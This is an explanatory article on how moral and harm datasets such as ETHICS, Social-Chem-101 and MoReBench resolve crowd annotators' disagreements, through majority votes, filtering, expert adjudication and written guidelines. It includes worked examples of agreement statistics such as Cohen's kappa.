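# Expert adjudication of crowd disagreement in moral and harm datasets

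## Why annotators disagree about moral labels, and where experts step in

Moral and harm datasets are collections of short texts, each labeled with a judgment. In a moral dataset, the judgment is about right and wrong, such as whether it was wrong to read a sister's diary. In a harm dataset, it is about offence, hate or danger. Developers use these datasets to train AI systems and to test how closely a finished system's answers match people's. Each text, scenario or conversation is called an item, and the people who judge items are called annotators. Many are crowd annotators, who have no special training and are paid for the work, usually through an online platform. Experts also take part, and their role matters most when annotators disagree about an item.

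### From item to label

Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality and interviewed ten researchers who had done such work. Their paper, *Data Annotation as Measurement*, divides the annotation process into four stages. The makers of a dataset first design the task by choosing the items and writing guidelines that tell annotators how to assign labels. They then recruit and train annotators and collect the labels. Next, they check the quality of the labels. Last, they repair poor labels or settle the final ones.

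An annotator's task is usually small. In *MM-SCALE* (2026), annotators look at a picture of a setting, read an action such as admitting to a theft and returning the goods, and rate how morally acceptable the action is. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) had three annotators judge each of 500 short scenarios. For the everyday cases, they chose between "morally wrong" and "not morally wrong".

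Each item now has several labels, but most uses need one. The most common method is to take the majority label, the one most annotators chose. Alternatively, an expert or panel can decide, which is called adjudication. Some dataset makers instead keep the whole label distribution and train on it as a "soft label". In *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023) reviewed the papers behind several hundred text datasets to see which method their makers had used. Among papers where several labels had to be combined into one, 34% reported majority voting and 14% reported that a skilled annotator decided manually. In 46% the method was unknown. The sample came from leading conferences, so less prominent datasets are probably no better documented.

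### Four sources of disagreement

The simplest cause of disagreement is carelessness, as when an annotator is tired or clicks through without reading. In *Why Don't You Do It Right?*, Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues (2023) studied tweets that crowd annotators had marked as offensive or not, and found an "offensive" label on the tweet "In a singular voice, art across the world".

Unclear wording or missing context is a fault in the item that even a careful annotator cannot fix. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) points out that whether a message containing a slur reclaimed by its targets is hate speech depends on who wrote it. Annotators who see only the text have to guess, and their guesses differ. One annotator may imagine that a rude comment is a reply to something worse and let it pass, a pattern that *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (2023) records for online toxicity. Wording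 causes problems too. *MORABLES* (2025), a test in which annotators pick the moral of a fable, reports a manual review of every fable on which both annotators missed the expected answer. In all, 152 fables had at least one answer option that needed replacing.

Annotators may also understand an item but disagree about what the label means. For *The Moralization Corpus* (2025), five people with the same written instructions marked which of 150 passages contained "moralizing" speech. The two student assistants found it in 23–24% of the passages, and the three experts found it in 38% on average. The project defined the word more broadly than people do in everyday use, and the students, who had only a few months' experience with the project, seem to have stayed closer to the everyday meaning. A label's purpose can also affect how people apply it. In *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, Fleisig,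 Blodgett and colleagues (2024) cite an experiment in which people judged either whether outfits had certain features or whether they violated a dress code that prohibited those features. People were less likely to find a violation than to find the features that constituted one.

Annotators also disagree because they hold different moral views. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), three annotators read 100 everyday dilemmas with the consequences written out. They agreed almost perfectly on what was good for the person described, but any two of them agreed only about two-thirds of the time on which decision was preferable.

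Harvey and colleagues distinguish similar sources of disagreement and propose remedies for each. Dataset makers can retrain or remove annotators who ignore instructions, rewrite instructions that leave the label open, and either add information to items that contain too little or drop those items. Makers have to identify the source before they choose a remedy, and they often get it wrong. Harvey and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which managers treated all low-agreement labels as errors and rejected the work of large groups of annotators, who then went unpaid. If unclear instructions had caused the disagreement, rejecting the work did not fix them.

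Sandri and colleagues assigned a main cause of disagreement to each of 2,574 tweets on which at least one of five crowd annotators had differed from the rest. They attributed 1,699 to subjectivity, 503 to ambiguous language, 360 to missing information and only 12 to carelessness. Carelessness was rare partly because the dataset's creators had already screened out unreliable workers. The subjectivity count is less reliable, because a linguist inferred the causes from the tweets and nobody asked the annotators. A tweet on a divisive topic could therefore count as a case of personal bias. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) makes much the same criticism. About 40% of the tweets also fitted more than one category.

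*ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments, had its annotators explain their own disagreements. Depending on the question, they had given identical answers for between 34% and 82% of comments. After they corrected slips and set aside differences where they accepted each other's answers as equally right, agreement was at least 72% on every question. They called most of the remaining disagreements subjective, usually because they had understood the comment differently. "Subjective" in these studies therefore covers differences in interpretation as well as in values, so the 1,699 tweets are not a count of moral disagreements.

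### What an agreement score measures

Makers of datasets usually summarise disagreement in one number, the inter-annotator agreement. The simplest version is the share of items on which two annotators gave the same label. Its weakness is that people who label at random also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

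Suppose annotators A and B label 100 acts.

| | B: wrong | B: not wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: wrong | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| A: not wrong | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

If two annotators label 100 acts and agree on 80, their observed agreement is 0.80. Each says "wrong" 60% of the time. If they labeled acts at random at that rate, they would agree with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.58. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

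Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more annotators. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It also works with missing labels and with ordered scales, such as "slightly wrong" to "very wrong". For the table above, alpha is almost equal to kappa.

A kappa of 0.58 is "moderate" on the Landis and Koch scale, which many papers use. Krippendorff regards labels with an alpha below 0.667 as unreliable. Klie and colleagues call such limits arbitrary and without theoretical foundation. Kappa depends on how lopsided the labels are. If A and B each said "wrong" 90 times and still differed on 20 acts, raw agreement would again be 0.80, but chance agreement would rise to 0.82 and kappa would fall to about −0.11. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) discusses this effect, usually called the kappa paradox.

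Even without the paradox, careful annotators can produce a low kappa. Here is an invented item: "I told my friend I was ill so that I could skip her birthday dinner and stay at home." Suppose that 70% of the people whose judgment the dataset is meant to record call this wrong and 30% do not, and that all of them have read it attentively, understand the label alike and would answer the same way next week. Two annotators drawn at random from this population agree with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. If half the items in a dataset divide people like this and the other half divide them the opposite way, with 30% saying "wrong", then the two labels are equally common overall. Chance agreement is therefore 0.50 and kappa is 0.16, which Landis and Koch would call "slight" agreement.

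The majority label is also unreliable here. Three annotators all agree on the birthday-dinner item only 37% of the time, and in about 22% of draws their majority label is "not wrong", even though most of the population judges the act wrong. With five annotators, the second figure falls to about 16%.

Real labels show the same thing less clearly. In *Moral Safety in LLMs*, Fleiss' kappa was 0.92 for what was good for the person described, but 0.32 and 0.36 for the two questions about the preferable decision. The same three people labelled the same dilemmas, so carelessness is a poor explanation of the gap. *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026) found that a language model with an added component for each annotator could learn how the annotators differed in classifying moral texts. Random mistakes would leave no pattern to learn, but consistently misreading the label would, so this result rules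 out noise but not error.

Even when annotators agree that an act is wrong, they can mean rather different things by it. The annotators of Machidon and colleagues agreed on 88% of final labels, with a kappa of 0.755. When they judged an everyday act wrong, they also picked the principles it violated from a list of ten, such as harm, honesty and gratitude. The overlap between annotators' choices (principles both picked, divided by principles either picked) averaged only 0.42. This is partly because of the measure, since two people who both pick harm score 0.5 if one of them adds disrespect.

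### Where experts come in

Experts enter this process at three points, and each of them can change what becomes of the birthday-dinner item.

Experts write or approve the guidelines. Under some guidelines, annotators give their own judgment, while under others they all apply one prescribed belief. If a rule states that small social lies are not wrong, annotators who follow it will all choose "not wrong", and a 70/30 split in their own opinions will never appear in the data.

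Experts also set gold labels, which dataset makers treat as correct. To check annotators, makers put items with these labels, called gold items, in an entry test or mix them into the work as control questions. Klie and colleagues found entry tests in 18% of the papers that reported human annotation and control questions in 9%. If the birthday-dinner item were a gold item labelled "wrong", a careful annotator from the 30% who disagreed with that label would be marked incorrect, and could lose the job after several such answers.

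Experts decide disputed items, those on which the labels differ by more than the dataset's rule allows. Their decision can override the crowd, meaning that the final label differs from the majority label. Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2024) describe an example from a dataset of chatbot conversations in *A Case for Moving Beyond "Gold Data" in AI Safety Evaluation*. A user asked a question that assumed an insulting claim about Asian people's bodies was true. The chatbot answered that it might not be the best one to ask, and asked why the user wanted to know. Of 104 crowd annotators, 70 judged the conversation safe, but the gold label, which one trust-and-safety specialist had set and five others had checked, was "unsafe". Anyone who adopts the gold label as final overrides the crowd, and can see this because the dataset includes every individual label. When a dataset's makers publish only the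 final labels, its users can't tell which ones override the majority.

Experts affect labels even when they don't override a majority. An expert who labels the birthday-dinner item "wrong" agrees with most of the population and, in most draws of annotators, with the annotators' majority. As under a simple vote, the final label doesn't record the view of the other 30%. Experts also influence labels through guidelines and gold items, which shape annotators' answers before there is a majority to override.

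An expert who replaces divided labels with a single one may be correcting an error or removing a view. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers, concludes that the field habitually mistakes views for noise and that majority voting routinely silences minorities. That is too sweeping to cover every disputed label, since the annotators of *ToxiREX* attributed some of their own disagreements to error, but the worry is sound. Fleisig and colleagues cite interviews by Kapania and colleagues in which practitioners could not tell whether annotators held a minority opinion or had departed from the instructions. A seven-to-three split looks the same whether the three were careless, lacked context, took "wrong" to mean "seriously wrong", or saw nothing wrong in skipping the dinner. An expert who settles on "wrong" corrects a mistake if the three were careless but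 removes a moral opinion if they saw nothing wrong, and the published label is the same either way.

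## How commonsense-morality datasets treat disputed items

In the best-known datasets of everyday morality, disputed items are discarded, decided by a majority of crowd annotators, or kept with their conflicting judgments. Experts almost never settle the disputes, though they do review labels in some datasets.

### How ETHICS filters out disputes

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 examples for testing whether language models can predict moral judgments that most people share. It has five parts. In the commonsense part, a narrator describes an action, and the model predicts whether the narrator clearly should not have done it. The justice part is about whether people have reasonable grounds for treating someone differently or for claiming to deserve something. The deontology part covers questions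 of duty, such as whether an excuse justifies refusing a request. The virtue part matches character traits to scenarios, and the utilitarianism part ranks events by how pleasant they are.

Crowd annotators wrote most of the examples. For the commonsense part, the team asked them for one scenario in which the narrator does something clearly wrong and another in which the narrator does not. It also avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment, so many disputes never entered the dataset. Other crowd annotators then relabelled the examples, and the team dropped those with too little agreement. The threshold differed between the parts:

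- For commonsense, justice and deontology, five annotators relabelled each example and at least four had to agree.
- For virtue, three annotators judged ten candidate traits per scenario, and a trait stayed only if all three agreed.
- For utilitarianism, seven annotators re-ranked each pair of neighbouring scenarios in a set. The set stayed if a majority confirmed every comparison.
- The longer commonsense stories came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was in the wrong. A story needed at least 100 votes, with 95% or more for the same verdict.

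With so few annotators, the first three rules let through more disagreement than they seem to. The birthday-dinner item splits the population 70/30, but if five people from that population label it independently, at least four of them agree 56% of the time. The table gives the same calculation for other splits.

| Opinion in the population | At least four of five agree | All three agree |
|---|---|---|
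| 50% / 50% | 38% | 25% |
| 70% / 30% | 56% | 37% |
| 90% / 10% | 92% | 73% |

In about 3% of draws, the four or five who agree on the birthday-dinner item choose "not wrong", against the view of most people. The utilitarianism rule is weaker still. Seven votes on one pair always produce a majority, so a four-to-three vote for the writer's ranking is enough to keep the pair. Hendrycks and colleagues write that they threw out sets with substantial disagreement, which overstates how strict this rule is.

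The Reddit rule is much stricter. An act that divides people 70/30 would almost never reach 95% in a hundred independent votes. But Reddit votes aren't independent, because readers see other people's verdicts before they vote, and the team counted the upvotes on comments that gave a clear verdict. In one story, a shop worker who was already in trouble lost his job because a customer complained. The customer's friends disagreed about who was at fault, but the Reddit vote was nearly unanimous and the label is "not clearly in the wrong".

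That label can hide a dispute, because it covers every act that isn't clearly wrong. Annotators who find the birthday-dinner item debatable could all choose that label, and the item would then pass the filter as a clear case. A developer would be wrong to read the label as "morally fine."

ETHICS also has a separate set of about 1,000 long Reddit stories on which voters were split, with agreement at 50% ± 10%. In one, the narrator accepts a promotion that means staying in town for at least ten years, without talking to a girlfriend who wants to leave. These stories carry no verdict. Stories with agreement between 60% and 95% appear in neither set, so a story that divided voters as the birthday-dinner item did would be missing. Users can't count the missing cases because the team did not save the raw data. For the relabelled examples, users can't tell a unanimous label from a four-to-one label.

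### What clear cases can teach

Clear cases are good for finding a model's mistakes. Hendrycks and colleagues gave BERT-base, a small language model, a sentence whose narrator makes paperclips from atoms "sourced from human bodies". The model assigned only a 59% probability to this being clearly wrong, compared with 97% for a blunter wording of the same act. Hardly anyone would defend the act, so the low figure reflects a fault in the model rather than a clash of values. If people disagreed about the act, 59% could be a fair estimate of opinion.

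People outside the group that made these judgments also agreed with many of them. The team had ten English-speaking annotators from India relabel each short commonsense test example, and their majority matched the published label 93.9% of the time. The researchers suspect that unfamiliar idioms and other misunderstandings caused many of the mismatches, but they didn't ask the annotators. A six-to-four vote for the published label counts as a match, so the figure doesn't measure how much the Indian annotators agreed with each other.

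A model trained only on clear cases gets no labels showing that people disagree. The team tested whether models could separate the disputed stories from the clear ones by how uncertain their predictions were. They measured the probability that a model was less certain about a random disputed story than about a random clear one, where guessing would score 50%. Three models scored 56%, 58% and 69%. The tests date from 2020, so these scores are weak evidence about current models, but the gap in the training data doesn't depend on the model. A high score on ETHICS shows that a model knows widely shared judgments, but doesn't show how the model handles a case like the birthday dinner.

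Hendrycks and colleagues state that ETHICS is not meant for moral dilemmas or for scenarios on which people significantly disagree. They also consider it large enough to test moral knowledge but too small to teach a model that knowledge.

### Majority votes and conflicting rules

Takeshita and Rzepka (2025) built *JETHICS*, a Japanese dataset of about 78,000 examples, using the ETHICS method. Crowd annotators wrote and labelled the examples, and three or four others checked each label. The majority decided the final label, and the team excluded examples on which the checkers were split. If "split" means a tie, the rule removes only two-to-two votes, and a two-to-one vote still produces a label.

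Agreement was acceptable overall, with a kappa of 0.61, but kappa was only 0.18 for utilitarianism. Takeshita and Rzepka think the checkers applied their own ideas of well-being, which vary a lot. They argue the dataset's quality did not suffer, because they had excluded examples with significant disagreement.

Most of the surviving items were probably clearer than the low kappa suggests, though the evidence is indirect. On items as divisive as the birthday dinner, about 22% of three-person majorities go against most people's view, so even a model that always predicted most people's view would match only about 78% of such labels. OpenAI's GPT-4o matched 93.4% of a sample of 1,000 utilitarianism labels. Greater clarity doesn't make the labels morally correct, and Takeshita and Rzepka don't claim that it does. They note that even if a whole society's agreement determined what is right, three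 or four people per example could not establish it.

In *Social Chemistry 101*, Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020) chose to keep conflicting judgments. They showed crowd annotators 104,000 one-sentence situations and asked for one to five "rules of thumb" about each, which produced the 292,000 rules in the Social-Chem-101 dataset. For "punching a friend who stole from me", one rule is that it is unacceptable to injure a person and another is that it is OK to want revenge, and nobody had to decide between them. The two rules can both be true, so keeping conflicting rules isn't the same as recording how people disagree about a single act.

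Annotators estimated how many people would agree with each rule. In most cases, this estimate is one person's guess about public opinion. Actual counts exist only for 400 rules, a small part of the dataset, which 50 annotators each labeled. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025) used those rules to compare the judgments of different groups. The public version of the dataset leaves out the annotators' gender, age and income, so the researchers had to ask the dataset's creators for this information. People using only the public version can see that annotators disagreed, but not whether their judgments differed by group.

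The Commonsense Norm Bank is the largest of these collections, with 1.7 million crowd judgments. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, used it to train Delphi, a system that answers moral questions about everyday situations. On examples it hadn't seen, Delphi matched the Norm Bank's judgment 92.8% of the time. This figure measures how well Delphi predicts crowd judgments, including any that most people would reject.

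The Norm Bank combines five older datasets, including ETHICS, Social-Chem-101 and Scruples (a collection of Reddit conflicts and paired actions), and so mixes their different ways of handling disputed items. Most disputed cases had already been removed from the ETHICS examples, while those from Social-Chem-101 could still conflict. Each entry pairs a situation with one judgment, so users can't tell from the entry how disputes were handled in its source dataset.

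### Where experts review the labels

*Assessing Moral Judgment by Large Language Models* (Clausen, Kutuzov and colleagues, 2026) surveys 45 datasets. The researchers distinguish four sources (the web, laypeople, scholars and language models) and record separately who supplied the scenarios and who supplied the labels. The separate records matter because experts can contribute to a dataset without judging anything in it. In MoralChoice, for example, scholars and a language model produced the scenarios, and laypeople labelled them.

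The survey names two datasets in which experts reviewed crowd labels or generated text. The first, the Chinese dataset *CMoralEval* (2024), draws on newspapers, academic papers and a television programme about moral norms, and its items were written with help from AI. It keeps hard cases, with 15,424 dilemmas and 14,964 clearer scenarios. For the second, *OffTheRails*, a language model wrote the scenarios from templates, and laypeople judged them.

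Clausen and colleagues list scholars among the label sources for both datasets, which suggests that the reviewers did more than correct grammar. They don't specify whether reviewers could replace a crowd label or only reject an item. The difference is large because changing a label is adjudication, while rejecting an item only filters the dataset, much as the four-of-five rule does.

Reviewers also need a standard to apply. CMoralEval includes a set of moral principles that, according to Clausen and colleagues, draw on Confucianism and the Chinese Communist Party's concept of civic morality. Someone who checks labels against those principles isn't giving an independent expert opinion on right and wrong. Of the 45 datasets in the survey, nine name a moral theory without explaining it, and eight more specify no theory.

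| Dataset | Who labels | What happens to disputed items | Individual labels published? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS: commonsense (short), justice, deontology | Five crowd annotators | Dropped unless four agree | No |
| ETHICS: virtue | Three crowd annotators | Trait dropped unless all agree | No |
| ETHICS: utilitarianism | Seven crowd annotators | Majority must confirm the ranking | No |
| ETHICS: long commonsense | Reddit voters | Dropped below 95% agreement; separate set for near-even splits | No |
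| JETHICS | Three or four crowd annotators check each label | Majority decides; split items dropped | Unclear |
| Social-Chem-101 | Crowd annotators, often one per rule | Conflicting rules kept | Yes, without demographics |
| Commonsense Norm Bank | Crowd annotators of five older datasets | Depends on the older dataset | One judgment per entry |
| CMoralEval | Laypeople, scholars and a language model | Dilemmas kept as a separate group; experts review | Unclear |
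| OffTheRails | Laypeople and scholars | Experts review | Unclear |

Harm datasets more often have experts decide the disputed items themselves.

### How early choices spread

Clausen and colleagues found that many moral datasets reuse older ones, and that the "vast majority" go back to ETHICS, Scruples or Social-Chem-101. But their table lists 27 linked datasets, including those three, and 18 independent ones, so at most 24 of the other 42 can descend from the three. Some of the links are also loose. In CMoralEval, for instance, rules from Social-Chem-101 served only as examples for generating new ones.

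Datasets that reuse older examples also inherit the filtering applied to them. MMLU, a widely used exam-style test for language models, took its moral scenarios from ETHICS. OpenAI later published a human-translated version of MMLU, and Global-MMLU took 10 of its 14 human-translated languages from that version. The translated questions still refer to moral standards in the United States in 2020, and they still omit the cases that divided the original annotators. Testing a model in one of those languages therefore partly tests whether it agrees with the votes of English-speaking annotators from spring 2020.

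How a dataset treats disputed items depends partly on which earlier dataset it builds on. Datasets that build on ETHICS inherit its preference for clear cases, while those that build on Social-Chem-101 inherit rules that nobody had to reconcile with one another. Dataset makers who reuse only the scenarios can avoid inheriting either approach by collecting new labels from different people and keeping all the answers. The survey's warning therefore applies most strongly to datasets that also reuse the labels.

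### What the critics' arguments support

Clausen and colleagues object that ETHICS is presented as representing theories from moral philosophy, but crowd annotators were left to turn those theories into examples. They advise against this and recommend that researchers from different disciplines do the work together, which on its face supports using experts.

The utilitarianism questions in ETHICS give a good reason to involve philosophers in designing questions. Utilitarianism holds that we should bring about the greatest well-being for everyone, but the annotators ranked events by how pleasant they would be for one person, from the viewpoint of a typical American. One pair compares biting into a sour apple with eating a laundry detergent pod. A philosopher would have noticed that this isn't a moral question. Expert labels would hardly have improved the answers, though, because philosophers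 have no special knowledge of which event is more pleasant.

Experts have a better claim to label items when the question is what a theory implies. Someone who knows Kant's ethics can judge whether a given excuse would release a person from a duty on Kant's view. That judgment doesn't show that Kant was right, and a utilitarian expert might reach the opposite verdict on the same case. Clausen and colleagues accept this and propose testing whether a model follows a stated theory consistently, without assuming that one theory is better than another. For data meant to describe what people think, they prefer representative surveys of laypeople. Their complaint therefore supports using experts to write questions and interpret theories, but not to decide whether skipping the birthday dinner was wrong.

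In *A Word on Machine Ethics*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) make a more basic objection to Delphi. When a crowd guesses the weight of an ox, the average can come close to the truth because the ox has a weight that anyone can check. Moral questions have no such check, so the average opinion is only an opinion, and it may be a bad one. The researchers point to prejudice against Roma people, which most of the population shares in some parts of Europe. They add that even if a system is trained on descriptions of opinion, each verdict it gives users is still a judgment about what is right or wrong.

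Jiang and colleagues describe Delphi as a model of people's judgments, not of moral truth. They rely on the philosopher John Rawls, who thought that ethical theory should reflect common moral judgments but that people should also give up popular beliefs that conflict with justice. By their own account, Delphi supplies only the common judgments. This is a fair defence of collecting the data, but a weaker defence of a system that answers "It's wrong" without indicating whose view that is.

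The objection of Talat and colleagues also applies to datasets that discard disputed items. A four-of-five rule requires more agreement than a simple majority, but people have agreed almost unanimously on beliefs that later generations found absurd. The objection doesn't show that experts should decide, either. Talat and colleagues want specialists from several disciplines on research teams, but they think moral views must remain open to public debate and challenge, and an expert's final label can end that debate just as a vote can. Adjudication also wouldn't catch the errors that worry them most, because if experts see only the items on which annotators disagree, they will miss any prejudice that all the annotators share.

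## Expert-written guidelines

Experts can settle a moral dispute before anyone labels an item by writing the answer into the guidelines. Whether they should depends on what the labels are for. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger et al. (2021) distinguish two ways of labeling data for natural language processing (NLP). In descriptive annotation, annotators report their own judgment. A researcher who wants to know what people find hateful needs these labels. In prescriptive annotation, annotators all apply the one belief set out in the guidelines, as they must when a social media company wants to train a model to enforce its content policy.

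Problems arise when dataset makers don't choose between the two approaches. Röttger and colleagues found that two of 11 English datasets of hate speech and other abuse clearly fitted neither. In one, the criteria for hate speech included using a "problematic" hashtag, which left each annotator to decide which hashtags were problematic.

### What guidelines decide

Prescriptive guidelines start from a definition, and defining hate speech means answering several moral questions. *Hate Speech Criteria* (Khurana, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2022) lists five: which groups count as targets, whether socially dominant groups are among them, whether it matters who is speaking, what kind of negative reference the text must contain, and what harm it must threaten. Even legal experts in neighbouring countries answer them differently. Belgian law, for example, protects groups defined by their language,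 while Dutch law does not. Guideline writers can leave dominant groups out, treat them like any other target, or count only the worst attacks on them, such as calls for violence.

Rules of inclusion and exclusion then turn these answers into criteria an annotator can check. Khurana and colleagues give the example "They should lock you up!" This is a threat, but they would not call it hate speech, because it doesn't refer to the person's membership of a group. If the speaker adds a slur against a group, it becomes hate speech.

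Bhandari (2023), in *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, goes through the same choices for an imaginary dataset about hatred of sexual minorities. A hateful text must contain a stereotype, a group characteristic or a slur, and must also insult sexual minorities or incite hatred, violence or discrimination against them. For prescriptive guidelines, Bhandari recommends adding examples with the correct label, so that annotators learn how to treat borderline cases.

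Guideline writers rarely foresee every borderline case, so dataset makers often revise the guidelines after a trial round. Röttger and colleagues explain that in prescriptive annotation, a disagreement means either that an annotator misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines were inadequate. Dataset makers correct the annotator in the first case and rewrite the rule in the second.

Suppose ten annotators label the birthday-dinner item in a trial round under the rule "Lying to a friend is wrong." Seven choose "wrong", and three choose "not wrong" because they assume the rule doesn't cover small social lies. The makers add a sentence: "This includes lies told to avoid an awkward conversation." In the next round, all ten choose "wrong", but the three may not have changed their minds about the dinner. If the makers publish only the second round, the item looks like a clear case.

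The revision process also has no way to record that an annotator understood the rule but thinks it is wrong. The makers can only treat this objection as an error or a gap in the wording.

### From definition to label: reclaimed slurs

Some gay people call themselves by an anti-gay slur to take away its force. For example, a post might read "Happy Pride to all my fellow", followed by such a slur. The post would meet the first condition of Bhandari's definition because it contains a slur, but whether it insults anyone depends on who wrote it and why.

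Khurana and colleagues suggest that a definition can exempt people who speak about their own group. They add that the speaker's purpose matters, so using an insulting word to justify the insult would be hate speech, but using it to reject the insult would not. The exemption is hard to apply when the speaker is unknown, and in Bhandari's example the researchers may choose not to collect information about speakers. The words "my fellow" are a clue, but a hostile writer could use them sarcastically. The guidelines therefore need a further rule for unknown speakers.

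| Rule | What the annotator needs to know | Label for the post |
|---|---|---|
| Every slur against a protected group is hateful | The words | Hateful |
| Reclaimed slurs are exempt if the speaker is known to belong to the group | The speaker's identity and purpose | Not hateful if both are confirmed |
| Reclaimed slurs are exempt if the text suggests that the speaker belongs to the group | The words and their tone | Probably not hateful |
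| Reclaimed slurs are exempt, but unknown speakers get no exemption | Whether the speaker is known | Hateful if the speaker is unknown |

The first rule would probably produce the highest agreement, since annotators only have to recognise a word. But annotators following it would also label gay people's speech as hateful, and a moderation system trained on those labels could remove posts by the people it was meant to protect. The third rule would keep more of those posts up but miss some abuse. Whoever writes the guidelines decides which mistake is worse, and annotators aren't shown that a choice was made.

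A separate label keeps some of the information. Bhandari describes a dataset by Vidgen and colleagues that has a category for "non-hateful slurs". The category still counts as non-abusive, but a user who disagrees can find these posts and relabel them.

### Applying a rule without accepting it

Röttger and colleagues tested how far guidelines can reduce disagreement. They took 200 Twitter posts on which the original annotators of an older hate speech dataset had split two to one. They randomly assigned 60 crowd annotators in the UK to three groups of 20. Each group labelled all 200 posts as hateful or not hateful, but with different instructions.

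| Question | Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | Give your own opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Set your feelings aside and follow detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Use a short definition: abusive, and aimed at a protected group | 72.5% | 0.15 |

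The first group's kappa is low despite 73.9% agreement because chance agreement was high, at about 67%.

Annotators who received the short definition agreed no more than those who gave their personal opinion, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which posts they disagreed about. Apparently, people given the definition still relied on their own views. A dataset whose annotators received only a sentence or two of guidance may therefore look prescriptive even though its labels record opinions.

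Earlier annotators had disagreed about every post, but with detailed guidelines, crowd annotators could apply a rule consistently. The gain in consistency was probably larger than it would be for an ordinary sample, which would include many clear cases.

The experiment doesn't show that the annotators accepted the rule. The researchers had told them to ignore their feelings, and no group answered both the personal question and the one about criteria, so nobody knows how many annotators labelled posts against their own opinion. High agreement also doesn't show that a rule is right. Annotators would agree almost perfectly if the guidelines called every post with an exclamation mark hateful. They could also agree because they all misread the guidelines in the same way, which is one reason dataset makers also test annotators with gold items.

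### Whether people can challenge the rules

Supporters of written rules can reply that people can at least see a rule and argue with it. If a majority of annotators label the birthday dinner "wrong", a critic sees only the label, but the critic could object directly to a guideline that says social lies are wrong. Röttger and colleagues make this point about annotation guidelines. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) makes it about Constitutional AI, a method of training a model on a list of written principles, which the public can debate more easily than the opaque choices of crowd workers. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* similarly defends the company's rules for its models' behaviour as a public reference point that people can criticise.

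This argument fails when the rules are secret. Facebook's moderators worked from 300 pages of guidelines that a whistleblower shared in 2021. Academic datasets have the same problem on a smaller scale. According to Röttger and colleagues, the makers of one large dataset of abusive tweets revised their categories to increase agreement but did not share comprehensive guidelines. Bhandari asks all dataset makers to release their guidelines.

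Published guidelines have gaps too. Röttger and colleagues note that even long legal definitions of hate speech leave room for interpretation, and Khurana and colleagues add that courts struggle to apply them consistently. When a rule doesn't cover an item, annotators use their own judgment, and the resulting label looks the same as one the rule determined. A critic who reads the guidelines would then wrongly credit or blame the rule for that label. Bias can also remain despite explicit instructions. Röttger and colleagues cite an experiment in which targeted prompts reduced racial bias in hate speech labels but did not remove it.

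People who had no part in writing the rules can also object only after the rules are written. Röttger and colleagues warn that choosing one belief for everyone can disregard minority views if marginalised people are left out. *CALMA* (2025) describes STELA, a method that tries to include them by deriving rules from a community's evaluation of sample dialogues. But researchers select the dialogues and set the themes in advance, so they still decide which questions the community answers.

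### Scoring criteria written by philosophers

A newer kind of guideline applies to answers that no single label can capture. For *MoReBench*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 moral dilemmas and had experts write a rubric, or list of scoring criteria, for each. A language model then checks which criteria an AI system's reasoning meets. Each criterion has a weight from −3 to +3, and meeting an undesirable one lowers the score.

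In one dilemma, the leader of a Himalayan expedition must decide whether to continue a climb for medical research after a climber, Alex, shows early signs of altitude sickness. A response earns 3 points for reaching a clear conclusion. It loses 3 points for recommending that the team leave Alex behind with a colleague, and another 3 for claiming that either continuing or turning back is "universally" correct. The experts had instructions to avoid relying on any moral theory, but the last criterion isn't quite neutral, because someone who believes a colleague's safety must always come first could lose points for saying so.

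Fifty-three experts wrote the 23,018 criteria. About 64% had a doctorate, and the rest had a lower degree and professional experience related to moral philosophy. Almost three-quarters were men, and 83% came from the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada.

These experts handled disagreement by revising rubrics rather than voting. One expert drafted a rubric, and a second, who had a record of writing good ones, revised it. The reviewer could add criteria, reword them, suggest new weights, and delete criteria that seemed invalid, with a comment explaining each deletion. The research team then checked the result. Chiu and colleagues say that two perspectives on each rubric, across a large number of rubrics, capture a distribution of views about good moral reasoning. However, users get only one rubric for each dilemma, and it doesn't show where the two experts differed.

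The reviewers also had to remove criteria that assumed a controversial moral claim, meaning one that "a substantial portion of moral philosophers disagree with." This is a sensible safeguard against one expert's pet theory, but it covers only controversy among philosophers, so a claim that they accept and much of the public rejects would pass.

Chiu and colleagues report a kappa of 0.75 between two experts who judged whether AI responses met criteria that others had written. As in the hate speech experiment, the figure measures how consistently people apply rules, not whether they would have written the same ones.

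The researchers also tested whether the rubrics favour one side of a dilemma. Experts wrote good arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 cases, and the two sets had average scores of 0.53 and 0.55. These similar averages are weaker evidence of neutrality than they seem, because the first set argued for a randomly assigned conclusion in each case. If half the rubrics favoured continuing and half favoured stopping, random assignment would tend to even out the averages. Comparing the two arguments within each case would be a better test.

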